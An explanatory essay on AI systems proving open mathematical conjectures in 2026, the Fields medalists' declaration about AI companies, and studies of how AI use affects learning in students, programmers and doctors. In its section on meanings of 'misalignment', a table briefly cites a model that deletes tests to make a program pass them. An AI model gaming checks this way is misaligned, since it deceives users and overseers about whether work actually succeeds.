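In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n^2.37 for the best earlier methods. For n = 10,000, this reduces the count from about 3 billion to 1 billion, ignoring constant factors, which can be large enough to make such methods useless in practice. Outside researchers have since proved the result again, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

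A new proof is better evidence of understanding than a successful check, since its authors must know which ideas they need. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, said in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* that if an AI finds a proof that people struggle to understand, they will try to prove the theorem themselves and may discover a different proof.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a second case, concerns quantum computers that answer yes-or-no questions about a long string of bits. If a quantum algorithm makes T look-ups, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, then the most influential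 remaining bit, and so on until it could estimate the answer for most inputs. A quantum computer would therefore seldom need exponentially fewer look-ups than an ordinary one on random data.

In early November a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), in The Quantum Insider, describes the discovery. Later that month Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

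With the earlier cases, this gives five important AI results that outside mathematicians had begun to absorb by December:

| AI result | Published in 2026 | What outside mathematicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Points one unit apart | May | Simplified the proof, improved the result and used related techniques on another conjecture |
| A nonsofic group | August | Explained the main ideas online |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up | September | Rewrote the proof at length and used it to prove further results |
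| Faster matrix multiplication | October | Proved the result again |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | November | Worked through the proof and understood it |

These cases are strong evidence that mathematicians will take up an AI idea if they care enough about the problem. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary results, because all five were important enough to attract volunteers, whereas OpenAI's October release alone covered 372 problems. 机器之心 reports that Litt asked what it would matter if a conjecture fell in the forest with nobody there to hear it. Many of the October proofs may go unnoticed in this way.

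The people who did this work also include established experts, who learned their subjects when doctoral students still had to solve problems themselves. Aaronson had been thinking about his conjecture since about 2009. The cases show that this generation can absorb AI proofs, but the medalists are also worried about the next generation.

### What studies of learning have found

The best evidence on how AI affects learning comes from schools and undergraduate courses. In one of the most relevant experiments, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school into three groups for four mathematics sessions. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving away the answer, and the third with only its books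 and notes.

During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books, and students with the tutor version scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group with books, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. The tutor therefore prevented the harm but did not improve what students could do alone.

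Newer studies of AI tutors disagree:

- **Sierra Leone:** Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average pupil up to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most.
- **Tennessee:** In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools that used Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those without the tutor, which pupils seldom used.
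- **An American university:** In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

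AI could be either safer or more harmful for doctoral students than for these pupils. Doctoral students have chosen their subject and already know a great deal, so they may be better at turning an AI explanation into real understanding. The results for strong pupils in Sierra Leone are weak evidence for this. But a school exam mostly tests known methods, while a doctorate is meant to teach people what to do when no known method works. A student could lose some of that ability and still do well in any of the tests used in these studies.

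### Applications and jobs

Figures for doctoral applications cannot yet show the effect of the autumn's results. Most students who began American doctorates in autumn 2026 had applied by January, before AI solved any of the problems in the table above. Most deadlines for the next intake are in December and January. The effect on thesis topics and first jobs will take longer to appear.

Mathematics is already losing students because of funding cuts, which will make the effect of AI harder to measure. According to Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse*, the United States lost 200 mathematics PhDs in a year because of cuts to graduate programmes. That is about a tenth of the roughly 2,000 doctorates in mathematics and statistics that American universities award annually. If applications fall in 2027, the reason may be AI, the shortage of funded places or both.

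Some mathematicians think universities should act before better data arrive. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written". But in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) thinks mathematicians would do better to focus on hiring, publishing and training students, which they control far more than they control trillion-dollar companies. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) of Princeton objects to asking what will happen to mathematics, because the question treats mathematicians as spectators. He thinks they should ask what they want to happen. Aaronson published the essay on his blog and, on the same page, advertised a survey on how FOCS, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science, should change.

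### Did the profession nurture its students before AI?

The medalists write that they nurture students and ideas "with great care". Pachter replies that every mathematician knows this is not true of all students and ideas. He chose most of his examples from fields close to the Navier–Stokes problem.

Juliusz Schauder earned his doctorate in 1923, but antisemitism kept him out of university posts, so he taught at a high school while doing serious research. After the Nazis rose to power, he asked mathematicians around the world for help, and many declined. The Germans later murdered him. Karen Uhlenbeck, who in 2019 became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, finished her doctorate in 1968. When she looked for a job after two temporary posts, people told her that universities did not hire women. MIT, Stanford and Princeton were interested in hiring her husband but not her. Pachter also writes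 that three years after he joined the mathematics department at the University of California, Berkeley, it lost an important federal grant because it had mentored its students poorly.

These examples refute the declaration's description of the past if it is a claim about the whole profession. They do not show how common neglect was or whether supervisors today are careless. The warning about AI could still be right, because a system that has treated many people badly can get worse.

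His cases also show that mathematicians often took better care of ideas than of people. Graduate students still learn the Leray–Schauder degree, a tool for proving that equations have solutions, although the profession failed one of the two men who created it. Nobody can count the ideas that were lost because their authors never got a job.

Pachter's objection matters most when deciding what should replace the old system. A proof let people without connections show their ability in a way others could check. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had once worked in a sandwich shop, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof about gaps between prime numbers, and within weeks he was famous. A similar manuscript from an unknown author today would be much weaker evidence of the author's ability, because a model might have written it. Oral examinations,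 seminars and references can replace some of the lost evidence, but they depend on established mathematicians being willing to listen, and Uhlenbeck's examiners would have been the same people who turned her away.

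## Can AI ask new mathematical questions, and what does June Huh say?

By December 2026, AI systems could suggest precise conjectures and find answers that few experts had expected. There was much less evidence that they could choose problems worth decades of study or invent concepts that other mathematicians would adopt. June Huh, one of the 25 signatories, had made a similar distinction in April, when he said he was sure AI could prove things but wanted to see it guess what to prove.

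Near the end of the declaration, as Tao posted it, the medalists write that years of training also develop "the ability to formulate new questions and ideas". They do not claim that AI lacks this ability. If AI does lack it, mathematics will run short of good questions once people stop learning to ask them. If AI can ask good questions, new mathematics could continue without people, although people might not understand it.

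### Huh's work on colouring and geometry

Huh grew up in South Korea, works at Princeton University and won the Fields Medal in 2022. He is best known for connecting combinatorics with geometry.

One of Huh's first results was about colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. With q colours, a triangle allows q choices for the first point, q − 1 for the second and q − 2 for the third, so there are q³ − 3q² + 2q ways to colour it. For a ring of four points, the number is q⁴ − 4q³ + 6q² − 3q. Without the signs, the coefficients are 1, 3, 2 for the triangle and 1, 4, 6, 3 for the ring. In the 1960s and 1970s, Ronald Read and Stuart Hoggar conjectured that such lists never fall and then rise, and that the square of each number is at least the product of its two neighbours. In the second list, for example, 6² = 36 is greater than 4 × 3 = 12.

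Huh proved this as a graduate student by showing that the coefficients also count intersections in a geometric space. Geometers already knew inequalities of this kind for intersections, so they could now answer the colouring question.

Mathematicians had made similar conjectures about matroids, which are more general objects. Huh's method covered only some matroids, and many of the others have no associated geometric space. In *An interview with Professor June Huh* (Finzi and McCambridge, 2026), he says that he and his collaborators gradually realised that the first proof had worked because it relied on a structure from Hodge theory, a branch of geometry. For other matroids, they would have to find or build such a structure themselves. He recalls "no moment of enlightenment".

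### What Huh has said about AI

In a lecture in Pittsburgh in April 2026, Huh challenged his audience to solve an open problem with AI. He said the next day that he did not expect the problem to be very hard, but that it differed from the Erdős problems that AI was solving. Most of those involve determining whether a given statement is true, whereas in his problem somebody first has to guess the answer.

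The problem is about convex shapes in the plane, which are shapes without dents. One can add two such shapes by adding every point of one to every point of the other. For example, adding x copies of a 1 × 1 square and y copies of an upright 1 × 3 rectangle gives a rectangle measuring x + y by x + 3y, with area x² + 4xy + 3y². The coefficients 1 and 3 are the areas of the original shapes, and half of the coefficient 4 is their "mixed area". The square of the mixed area is always at least the product of the two areas (here 4 and 3). Any three non-negative numbers that obey this rule are the two areas and the mixed area of some pair of convex shapes.

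Three shapes have three areas and three mixed areas, and mathematicians have known since 1938 which lists of six numbers are possible. Four shapes have ten such numbers, and the condition that works for three shapes is no longer enough. Huh (2026) gives an example in *Volume polynomials* in which all four areas are zero, so the shapes must be line segments, and every pair spans a parallelogram of area 1. Three segments can meet these requirements if they run from the origin to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A fourth would have to end at one of (±1, ±1), where it would span an area of 0 or 2 with the segment to (1, 1). The old condition therefore allows ten numbers that no four shapes have.

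Huh told his interviewers that AI systems were probably "pretty capable" of proving a correct guess. He wanted to see examples of them making such guesses, because he thinks this skill separates really good mathematicians from ordinary good ones. He said it depends on intuition and is "not about logic processing".

One of Huh's own good guesses turned out to be slightly wrong. In the same survey, he conjectured which lists of ten numbers could be the volumes of the three-dimensional shadows of a five-dimensional convex body. Helen W. J. Zhang and Chengdong Zhao then found a list that met his condition but didn't come from any such body. Shouda Wang noticed that the volumes from actual bodies could come arbitrarily close to this list. Huh added a revised conjecture that also allows limits of such lists, and it remained open.

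Six months after the Pittsburgh lecture, AI had a small part in his research. In *Correlation inequalities for volume polynomials*, Huh, Michałek and colleagues (2026) proved a large family of inequalities that includes several older ones. They also asked whether the new inequalities followed automatically from the older theory, and an example showed that they do not. According to the paper's AI disclosure, ChatGPT-5.6 helped find the example. The human authors had decided what to look for, and they also listed three basic questions about these polynomials that remain unanswered.

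Huh's views on the declaration itself are less clear. The South Korean newspaper Edaily (2026) put his name first in its headline, but 홍 (2026), in *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*, and 정 quote only the joint text. The medalists' complaint about "true/false" statements resembles the distinction he drew in April, but that doesn't show that he wrote it.

### Conjectures, problems and concepts

Mathematicians make new questions in at least three ways.

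Mathematicians pose precise conjectures. In about 1792 the teenage Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of primes and guessed that roughly 1 in every ln n numbers near n is prime. Near a million, that is about 1 in 14. His rule predicts about 78,630 primes below a million, and the actual count is 78,498. Anyone could test the guess against longer tables well before two mathematicians proved it in 1896.

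They also choose problems that turn out to be fruitful. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Seventy years later Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the number theorist Ken Ono describes a consequence Hilbert could not have foreseen, a polynomial whose positive values at whole-number inputs are exactly the primes.

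The third way is to invent a concept. Around 1830 Évariste Galois developed finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many members in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. For example, the remainders 0, 1 and 2 after division by 3 form a finite field. Galois found larger ones, such as the nine numbers a + bi, where a and b are each one of these remainders and i² = −1. Efim Zelmanov, another signatory, told Guangming Daily (2026) that finite fields had almost no practical use for a long time, but that secure communication and financial transactions now rely on them.

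Judging a problem takes longer than judging a conjecture, and judging a concept takes longer still. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. AI companies therefore have no training signal for concepts that is as quick as checking a proof by computer.

### AI and conjectures

Computers generated conjectures long before LLMs. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced many about networks. One was that the average distance between points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. Fan Chung published a proof in 1988.

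Machine learning has since helped people find less obvious patterns. In 2021 a Google DeepMind model learned to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of Oxford worked out which measurements the model was using and wrote down a conjecture. It was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version.

Ono says that computers also gave the first hints of his formulas for detecting primes. One of them compares two quantities for each whole number n from 2 upwards:

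- Multiply n² − 3n + 2 by the sum of the divisors of n.
- Write n as as + bt in every possible way, with positive whole numbers and s smaller than t. Add up the products ab and multiply the total by 8.

The two results are equal exactly when n is prime. For n = 5 both are 72, while for n = 4 they are 42 and 24.

The closest result to the example Huh wanted came in autumn 2026, after his lecture. OpenAI's model showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, although many researchers had expected 2. Nobody had asked the model to prove this value. But OpenAI published the faster method a month before the proof that no method does better, so the model may have reached the answer by calculation, without guessing it first. Huh's problem also requires a complete set of conditions rather than a single number.

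Most of the year's other famous results answered questions that people had already made precise. Gowers's *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, published on 12 August, discusses the ten results that OpenAI had just announced. One concerned how many guests a party needs to guarantee that some three all have the same relationship to one another, if every pair of guests has one of k relationships. For two relationships, the answer is six. The model proved that the number grows faster than exponentially as k increases, a result Gowers had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime.

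Proving this requires showing that there are very large parties without such a trio. The nonsofic group was also an object with a property that people had specified. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* summarises Gowers's post as a warning about this pattern, but also quotes him saying that LLMs "can find proofs of difficult statements as well".

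The strongest example of a proof came in November, when Alpöge used Claude to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to Xinhua (2026), he published four pages of explanation and about 17 million lines of code. The original hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how much the true number of primes can differ from a prediction like Gauss's. For primes below a million, it allows an error of about 550, and the actual error is about 130. An AI system can therefore answer one of the deepest questions in mathematics, but in this case a person came up with the question.

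### AI and the choice of problems

The best example of people taking up a problem that came from AI began in 2022. Yang-Hui He and colleagues had trained programs to sort elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, by how plentiful their rational solutions are. The programs did this surprisingly well. Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, averaged the data to find out why and saw waves that no one had predicted. The group called them murmurations, after flocks of starlings, and number theorists have since proved that similar waves exist in related settings. The programs' success prompted the investigation, but it was a person who noticed the waves and thought them worth studying.

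Ono said in 2025 that mathematicians would never be obsolete because AI "doesn't know how to generate good questions". He meant questions that drive a theory, not the follow-up questions that chatbots offer. He said a mathematician might ask 30 intermediate questions over 20 or 30 years on the way to the one she wants to answer. His judgement is now old, and Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) reports that he has since taken leave from his university to become the founding mathematician at Axiom Math, an AI startup.

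Some companies want to automate this work too. The founder of an AI mathematics startup told Turing Post about plans for one model that proposes questions and a second that tries to answer them with proofs. The first would learn from the second's successes and failures. This could produce an endless supply of training problems at the right level of difficulty. But difficulty is a poor guide to importance. For example, multiplying two enormous numbers by hand is difficult but mathematically unimportant.

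János Pach of the Rényi Institute in Budapest expects people to keep a role in choosing questions. In March he said that Erdős's most important problems continued to stand the test of time (Rényi Institute, 2026). After AI refuted Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart, he argued that future mathematicians must be ready to ask AI good questions (Rényi Institute, *Mathematicians of the Future Must Be Prepared to Ask Good Questions*, 2026).

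### AI and new concepts

Early in 2026, Hairer told a student that mathematics was quite safe because he had seen no plausible example of an LLM producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reported the exchange in March. His claim about new ideas is out of date. Within weeks, Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem 1196 with a strategy that surprised specialists. Castelvecchi notes that Price had no formal training in mathematics, so the strategy almost certainly came from the model.

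A new strategy for one problem still falls far short of a concept like finite fields. Zelmanov said in June that AI's use of number theory on Erdős's unit-distance problem was stunning, but he thought AI still lacked deep strategic thinking.

Models invent terms all the time, which was one of AGMAI's complaints about their proofs. A definition becomes valuable when other people find they need it. By December 2026, there was no well-known example of mathematicians building a theory around a concept from an AI system. The most capable models were only months old, so this is weak evidence that they can't produce such a concept.

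### What would show that AI can do it?

| Task | Convincing result | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Guess an answer | A model finds the complete conditions for Huh's four shapes, and somebody proves them | The answer was already in an obscure paper |
| Choose a fruitful problem | Specialists who do not know which questions came from AI take them up as often as those from leading mathematicians | Publicity or funding attracts people to the AI's questions |
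| Invent a concept | People in several fields use an AI's definition to simplify old proofs and ask new questions | The model repeated an idea it had seen in training |

Researchers could test whether AI can invent concepts, without waiting decades, by training a model only on mathematics written before a certain date and seeing whether it proposes something that people invented later. A good candidate is the tautological bundle, which Huh mentioned in his April interview. Christopher Eur and his collaborators found this structure, which recovers almost everything Huh had done in that area and goes further. Huh said that in retrospect it was the obvious thing to consider, but he had never imagined it. Their paper appeared in 2021, so researchers would have to train the model only on earlier texts and ask it for new ideas without hinting at the answer.

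## What does "misalignment" mean here, and does it reach beyond mathematics?

The signatories use "misalignment" to describe both companies whose goals conflict with those of mathematicians and work whose results no longer serve its original purpose. Neither problem requires an AI system to malfunction. The signatories expect other professions to face the same difficulty. Experiments with programmers and a study of doctors suggest that people can lose understanding or skill when AI supplies the results. However, most customers in those professions want the results.

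### Three meanings of the word

| What is misaligned | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend | A model told to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests | Better training and monitoring |
| A company's aims differ from those of the people its product affects | A company chooses mathematical problems for their publicity value | Regulation, independent funding or public pressure |
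| The results of work no longer serve the purpose the work once had | A student hands in a correct proof that she does not understand | New ways to teach, examine and reward people |

The medalists write in the declaration's first paragraph that the goals of the companies and the mathematical community are "severely misaligned". They don't complain anywhere in the declaration that a model disobeyed its makers. Sloman described this conflict between companies and mathematicians more concretely in June. Mathematicians choose questions that may lead to new techniques, whereas companies may choose questions that show off their models but have little effect on mathematics.

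The text that Tao posted also describes a "misalignment between the outcome of the use of AI and its initial purpose". The signatories evidently mean the purpose of the work, since they go on to ask how people can keep sight of "what that work was meant to achieve". Read literally, though, "its" refers to the use of AI.

A model can therefore do what its makers want and still cause the harm the medalists describe. OpenAI told some of its agents to prove that a fluid can blow up, and they proved it. The agents would still have followed their instructions if nobody had learned anything from the proof and students had left the subject.

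Either of the two problems the medalists complain about could also occur without the other. Students could hand in work they did not understand even if no company cared about publicity, and a company could solve a problem purely to impress investors but publish a proof clear enough for everybody to learn from.

A more obedient model might even worsen the loss of understanding, since it would more reliably do the part of the work its user would have learned from. AI researchers could reply that a well-aligned model should serve people's long-term interests as well as their immediate requests, and so should sometimes teach instead of answering. But many people just want the answer, and they would probably switch to a model that gave it to them.

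### The argument about other professions

The medalists see "a general threat to intellectual work". The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* had already expressed solidarity with other researchers and creative professions. Howlett reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians launched the same week as the September declaration, also regards mathematics as a test case.

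With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. In many professions, people have gained understanding by producing results.
2. AI systems can increasingly supply those results directly.
3. People who get results from AI will not gain the same understanding in another way unless somebody makes sure that they do.
4. The understanding is worth having even when AI supplies the results.

If all four premises are true, people may lose something valuable unless they protect it. The signatories state the first two and mostly assume the others. It is easy to accept that people learn by producing results. A junior lawyer who reads a hundred contracts to find one clause, for example, also learns how contracts go wrong. How much AI can supply depends on the profession. Experiments can test whether people still learn when they use AI, but whether the understanding is worth having is partly a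 value judgement.

### Programming

Programming is a good test because AI can already do much of the work, and researchers can measure how well people understand a program by asking questions about it or hiding errors in it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a code library for running several processes at once. The assistant could write complete, correct solutions. The programmers then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used. Those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower, and the average AI user did worse than about three-quarters of the people without AI. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some members spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

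How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking about the code, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, publicised the result although it sells AI for programming.

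A second experiment tested whether people understand programs they have just written with AI help. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

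The agent users produced better games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. Even the agent users who checked the changes file by file understood less, on average, than the chatbot users. When the students had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did slightly better because they started with better code. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that advantage, the agent users did worse.

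Most students still wanted an agent. Those who had used the chatbot rated their preference for an agent in future tasks at 3.9 on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 2.7 for another chatbot. One of them asked what was "the point of learning all this" if AI could build it.

The newest experiment, reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), compares the gain with the loss. Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short piece of code themselves and another with an LLM. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces of code and asked the participants to find them. Because everyone worked under all three conditions, differences in ability between people largely cancel out.

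| | Self-written code | Code written with AI | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

On these figures, AI saved about ten minutes of writing but added half a minute to each search of the code. A programmer would have to search about 20 times to lose the time she had saved, though she would also miss more errors. For a small program that nobody will need to change much, using AI is well worth it.

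The trade-off may be worse for larger programs. Three participants noticed little or no difference in these small tasks but expected a bigger one in larger programs. Ten admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self".

Something like this is already happening in software projects. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software engineers, describes teams that knowingly accepted working code before they could explain or safely change it. When bugs appeared, some developers asked AI to find and fix them, then ran tests to check that nothing else had broken. A team may never need the understanding it gave up if AI can both write and maintain the code, but it will need that understanding urgently if AI fails to fix an important bug.

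All three experiments used models much weaker than the best models of December 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes for people to fix, but they also let people hand over more of the work. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people understand less of what they have not written, but much weaker evidence about how much this will harm them.

### Medicine

Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In many clinics, software now marks suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had been using it.

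They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors did all of them without AI. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

These doctors seemed to lose a skill they already had, so the finding goes further than the programming experiments, in which people failed to learn a new one. It is less certain, though, because nobody assigned the examinations at random, and differences in patients or season between the two periods may have affected the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors' unaided performance declines after they use AI.

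It matters more to patients whether doctor and software together find more adenomas than the doctor used to find alone. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that randomised trials suggested they do, but that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this. If the software helps only a little, a loss of skill could cancel the benefit, especially when the software is unavailable.

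### Can people use AI and still learn?

The medalists also mention creative professions, but there is less evidence about them. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing on tasks such as Facebook posts and performance reviews. The improvement disappeared when the same people then wrote without AI. They had apparently learned little from it, though this does not show that they became worse writers.

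AI has also clearly helped people build skills in some cases. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and guided them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile. The participants did the work and the AI commented on it, whereas in the programming experiments the AI could do the work itself. The mixed results from schools and universities also suggest that this difference matters.

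Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is reducing skills across the population. The companies' records cover millions of conversations but do not show what users can later do alone. Experiments measure this, but rarely with more than about a thousand people. These findings support a warning that people may lose understanding unless they protect it, but not a prediction that most people will lose it. The medalists give roughly the same warning about other professions.

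Understanding could also disappear because fewer beginners get the chance to acquire it. Fan cites early studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, and good ways of using AI at work do not help people who never get a first job.

### What makes mathematics different

Software such as Lean can check every step of a proof. But tests check a program only in the cases somebody thought to try, and a medical examination can miss an adenoma. Programmers and doctors therefore have a practical reason to keep their skills, because they may have to notice when AI is wrong. Lean removes much of this reason in mathematics, so mathematicians have to defend understanding as valuable in itself or as a source of later discoveries.

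A firm that buys software can decide whether it needs programmers who understand the code, and it suffers the consequences if it decides badly. Governments, universities and foundations pay for most pure mathematics, and they have rarely had to decide whether they were paying for answers or understanding, because the same people produced both. If AI supplies the answers cheaply, these funders will have to decide which one they are paying for.

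Mathematicians are also unusual in saying that understanding is their product. Collas calls the part of mathematics that machines can now produce the "residue" of the work, and few programmers would describe a working program that way. A correct payroll program written by AI still serves its original purpose, because employees get paid. The programmer misses the understanding that comes from writing it, but that understanding is a useful by-product. The medalists' phrase about an outcome that no longer fits its "initial purpose" therefore describes mathematics, as they see it, much better than it describes programming. Some mathematicians, such as Gowers, would describe the purpose of mathematics somewhat differently.

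### Do outsiders need anyone to understand?

The strongest reply to the medalists is that people outside a profession often want its answers and do not care how its members reached them. Nguyen writes in *Proofs and Prompts* that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury", since the natural world is full of useful things that nobody fully understands. In a gentler comparison, the economist Joshua Gans recalls in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that he would go to a library shelf for one book and find a more interesting one beside it. People who search online have lost this way of making discoveries, but Gans himself has not been inside a library for decades.

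The reply is right about a cure. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation, and patients benefited throughout. If AI found a safe and effective cancer drug, it would be cruel to withhold it until somebody understood how it worked. The reply is also right about many programs. Balepur and colleagues accept that finishing quickly may be enough for a personal project. Eleven of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed were more comfortable leaving code to AI when it was simple, unimportant or easy to check.

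But a cure works in this way only because doctors can test it on patients. Outsiders depend on someone who understands the subject when nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, or when an answer has to change. A firm may be happy with a payroll program that none of its staff understands until the tax rules change and the AI's update pays everyone the wrong amount. Sometimes outsiders also want the reasons for an answer, as a convicted defendant is entitled to the reasons for the verdict.

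The reply is weaker still for a problem such as Navier–Stokes, because outsiders have little use for the bare answer. Any benefit to them will probably come later, from ideas they cannot request in advance. Sanderson worries that outsiders will think proof-generating machines have made mathematicians obsolete, which mathematicians consider a misunderstanding of their contribution. He believes mathematicians are responsible for correcting it. They will have to persuade people who may never notice the loss, whereas employees will tell a firm if its payroll program is broken.

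## How did the press and the mathematical community respond?

Publications in the United States, France, India, Russia and China covered the declaration within three days. Most articles described its argument fairly accurately, but several headlines presented it as a protest against AI itself or against OpenAI. Mathematicians disagreed about what to do next. By 21 October, about 1,000 people had joined an association whose members promise not to work with AI companies. That week, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard and recommended lasting partnerships with industry.

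### How the headlines compared with the text

The medalists argue that companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as benchmarks, and they warn that other professions face similar trouble. Headline writers often simplified this by reporting that the medalists opposed AI itself, had named OpenAI or had accused someone of taking another person's work, none of which is in the declaration.

In Russia, Lenta.ru's *25 ученых-математиков подписали открытое письмо об опасности искусственного интеллекта* (2026) describes the declaration in its headline as an open letter about "the danger of artificial intelligence". The article itself is more careful and mentions that the medalists think AI can speed up research. But it says the consequences will depend only on people and their principles, whereas the medalists say they depend largely on the people who control the technology. It ends with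 a Russian cybersecurity expert who says that humans have AI completely under control. He was responding to reports that American companies were developing emergency shutdown mechanisms, a different subject from the medalists' complaint.

According to the headline of Howlett's Scientific American article, the medalists decry an "AI invasion of their discipline". In the article itself, he identifies the invader as the tech industry, which fits the declaration better. He also quotes the medalists calling the mathematical community "a miniature version of humanity", whose members take many different approaches but share core values. Gowers's main doubt about the declaration is whether mathematicians share the values it describes.

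The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 used the headline "AI companies are destroying mathematics", which overstates the complaint. The medalists call the companies' push harmful but describe destruction only as a possibility. The article itself says that the medalists object not to AI doing mathematics but to the way companies announce results. This is too narrow, because they also object to the use of open problems as benchmarks, and a company could use them that way while publishing beautifully written papers.

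机器之心 also connected the declaration with warnings from people leaving AI companies that week. Joe Benton, who was moving from Anthropic's safety team to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had written that humanity might not survive the race to build machines smarter than any person. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said neither company was acting responsibly. The outlet saw in all of these warnings the same gap between AI's progress and its proper goals. The comparison is loose because the medalists do not discuss human survival.

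Hindustan Times ran the headline "Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods". *The Economist* had framed the story the same way. This framing goes beyond the text of the declaration, but Tao evidently did not find it misleading, since he recommended the *Economist* article when he invited others to sign.

The Hindustan Times subheading gives the number of medalists as 24 instead of 25. Part of the Maddmaths! page has the same number, so an early list of 24 names is a more likely explanation than a miscount.

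Caixin's *科技公司疑“截胡”人类成果 25位菲尔兹奖得主联名抗议* (2026) focuses mainly on credit in its headline, which says that technology companies are suspected of snatching human results. The Chinese verb, 截胡, comes from mahjong, where one player can take the tile that another was waiting for to win. It describes Buckmaster and Alpöge's quarrel with OpenAI much better than it describes the declaration. The subheading is close to what the medalists wrote, emphasizing the threat to every creative profession that depends on intellectual training.

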